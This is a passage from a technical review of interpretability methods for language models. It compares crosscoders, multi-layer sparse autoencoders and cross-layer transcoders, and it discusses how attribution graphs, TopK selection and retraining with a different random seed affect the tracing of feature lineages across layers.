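$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_l W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\, h_l + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{h}_l = W_{\text{dec}}^{l}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}^{l}$$

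In a crosscoder, each feature has one activation for the whole model, but its direction can change from layer to layer. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on an 18-layer model and found that it reached a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of features. The separate SAEs evidently learn many of the same concepts over and over. But at large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much training as the separate SAEs to reach the same loss.

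Decoder matching assumes that a feature keeps a similar direction from layer to layer, and crosscoders provide independent evidence about this assumption. Most crosscoder features kept their directions across layers much better than chance, but they still drifted substantially, even where the feature remained strong. One feature persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly. A flow graph would probably lose that feature or link it to a different one.

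MLP blocks seem to cause some of this drift. Lindsey and colleagues trained another crosscoder on the stream before an MLP block and on the block's output. Features fell into three clear groups: those found only before the block, only in its output, or in both. For features in both, the correlation between the two directions was positive on average, but it was fairly low and varied a lot. The block apparently passes on many concepts along a different direction, which suggests that it can contribute even when $s^{(M)}$ is low.

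Because a crosscoder feature has one activation shared across layers, the crosscoder can't show whether a concept at layer 5 causes the same concept at layer 12. It treats them as one feature because they occur on the same data, and it may also combine two unrelated directions that always fire on the same tokens. In the basic version, later layers also help determine the feature's activation, which makes it awkward to describe an early feature as a cause of what follows. Lindsey and colleagues tested causal versions whose features read only one layer and write to that layer and later ones.

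### When the direction has to stay the same

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) instead trained a single SAE on residual vectors from every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. Each feature has the same encoder and decoder at every layer, but its activation can vary. They expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active in all later layers.

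Over many tokens, a typical feature was active at many layers, but on any one token it was often active at only one. For example, if a feature fires at layer 2 on half its tokens and at layer 4 on the other half, the variance of its layer number is 1 over all tokens and 0 on each token. If it fired equally at both layers on every token, both variances would be 1. In the Pythia models that Lawson and colleagues studied, the variance on a single token was only about 1% to 10% of the variance over all tokens.

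This result is a problem for the simplest picture of a lineage, in which one direction carries a concept from layer to layer on the same text. The features that a flow graph links might fire at different layers on different tokens. The result could also occur if a concept's direction changes between layers, because a fixed encoder would stop detecting it. But Lawson and colleagues got similar results after applying learned transformations that should make the layers' directions more comparable.

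Part of the effect may also come from TopK, which allowed each vector only 32 active features. A concept that was still present but ranked 33rd would count as gone. Features were active at more layers in larger models, where neighbouring vectors are more alike, so lineages in Gemma 2 2B may persist across more layers than they did in these small models.

### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

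A cross-layer transcoder shortens chains in a way that keeps the order of cause and effect. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and help predict the MLP output at that layer and every later one. For layer $l$, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, write the prediction as

$$\hat{y}_l = \sum_{k \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l}\, a_k$$

where $a_k$ holds the activations of the features that read layer $k$. They use these features to build an attribution graph, which shows how a model arrived at a particular output on a particular prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the transcoder's errors. The link from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

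$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The weight $w_{s \to t}$ combines the source feature's decoders with the target feature's encoder, and includes both the direct route through the residual stream and the routes through attention. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on the prompt, so the links into a feature add up to its pre-activation. In the earlier toy ablation example, an attribution graph would have two links, 3.2 from the residual predecessor and 1.8 from the MLP predecessor, for a total of 5.

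Unlike a flow graph, an attribution graph applies to only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also looked for links that hold across prompts by computing the direct weight $V_{st}$ between features without using any text. Many of the largest weights joined features with no sensible relation. Features that never fire together can still have a large weight between them, which Ameisen and colleagues call interference.

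Their partial solution multiplies each weight by the source's average activation when the target is active, counting strong target activations more:

$$V_{st} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}$$

The adjustment multiplies each weight by the source feature's average activation when the target fires. A weight of 2 between features that never fire together becomes 0, and a weight of 0.5 becomes 1.5 if the source averages 3. More of the top links made sense after this adjustment, although the ranking came to depend heavily on joint activation. The S2S coupling matrix isn't adjusted this way, but it could be, using ordinary text.

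### What shorter chains can hide

For a prompt with an analogy about capital cities, paths from input to output averaged 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with transcoders trained separately for each layer. With the separate transcoders, one path contained seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features at layer 1, essentially keeping only the first member of the lineage.

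The shorter graph may leave out something the model does. In the longer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then strengthened each other through several layers, which the shorter graph doesn't show. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model with a known multi-step computation. The outputs matched, but the transcoder wrongly explained the computation as several one-step computations.

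The penalty that keeps features sparse can encourage such shortcuts. Ameisen and colleagues base their penalty on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 at each of four layers has a concatenated length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four separate features that each write one such vector have lengths totaling 4. One early feature can therefore incur a smaller penalty than a faithful chain of four.

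Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by ablating features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of the ablation. This is direct evidence that links between features can predict the effects of interventions. Neither flow graphs nor S2S yet have such evidence to the same degree. But the links in Ameisen and colleagues' graphs come from activations and from weights along the model's own pathways, not from similar feature directions.

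The predictions also got worse over later layers, starting from a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between the predicted and actual effects one layer after a change. Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph doesn't show why the model attends to particular tokens. For example, if a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led the model to predict "Sally" again, but not why the model attended to it.

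According to Neuronpedia, several groups have since built their own tools for attribution graphs and reproduced many of the original findings. Training still takes a lot of compute. For example, it took 17 hours on eight H100 processors to train a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B on 300 million tokens with the open library *CLT-Forge* (2026).

### Effects lost between two dictionaries

Passing an effect from one dictionary to the next can lose most of it. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, used two methods to predict how ablating a feature would change the features two layers later in small Pythia models. The first method predicted the change in the middle layer's features, converted it back into a residual vector and continued from that vector. The second followed the change through the residual stream and used features only at the end.

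An error of 0 means a perfect prediction, and predicting no change gives an error of 1. The first method had an error of 0.884 and the second 0.053. Going through the middle features drops whatever the middle SAE fails to reconstruct, and that part is essential. Using a lineage to predict effects has the same weakness at every hop, though the lineage may still describe well where a concept appears.

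TopK causes another problem, even over a single layer. A tiny change in score can take a feature just below the cut-off from zero to a substantial activation. In five public pairs of SAEs, ablating one feature changed which features the next SAE kept in 74% to 89% of cases. Attribution graphs normally include only the features that were active before the ablation, so they miss those that become active after it.

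Li added the predicted change to every feature's score and applied TopK again. In one pair of SAEs for Pythia-70M, this cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, but the improved activations were worse at predicting the ablation's effect on the model's choice of verb form. The features that enter and leave the TopK selection make the change in the residual vector look larger than it is, and a matching change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancels the excess. So, at least with TopK, whether a successor switches off is an unreliable measure of how much an ablation matters.

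### The same graph from another seed

A lineage would be more convincing if it reappeared after retraining the dictionaries. Li tested this for attribution graphs by training pairs of SAEs on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M from different random seeds. The links between two SAEs form the matrix

$$W = E\,J\,D$$

where $D$ contains the earlier SAE's decoder directions, $E$ the later one's encoder directions, and $J$ describes how a small change passes through the layer on a given text. The S2S coupling matrix has no $J$ because its decoders already predict the layer's output.

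Li translated a graph from one seed to another by rewriting each feature direction as a weighted sum of a few directions from the other seed. The score is the share of the original graph's squared size that the translation reproduces.

| Part of the original graph | Translation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All features | One-to-one matching | 0.22 |
| All features | Weighted sums | 0.57 |
| Active features only | Weighted sums, using all of the other seed's features | 0.85 |
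| Active features only | Weighted sums, using only the other seed's active features | 0.47 |

Much of the graph reappears when the dictionaries are retrained with a different seed, but mostly not as links between the same individual features. Only 20% of decoder directions could be written using a single direction from the other seed's dictionary. One-to-one matching, which SAE Match assumes, therefore recovers little of the graph.

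The drop from 0.85 to 0.47 comes mainly from features just below the TopK cut-off. Restoring the 10% of inactive features closest to the cut-off recovered 73% of the drop, while restoring a random 10% recovered 11%. A feature that is barely active with one seed may correspond to several that are barely inactive with another. Two SAEs that started from the same weights but saw the training data in different orders had almost as large a drop, 0.34 compared with 0.38.

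These SAEs describe one pair of layers in a very small model, and nobody has run the same test on a flow graph or on S2S chains. If the result holds for them too, retraining the dictionaries would often change which features appear in a lineage, even if the information passing between the layers stayed the same. A group of related features at each layer would then be a more stable unit than a single feature, but the graph would be harder to read.
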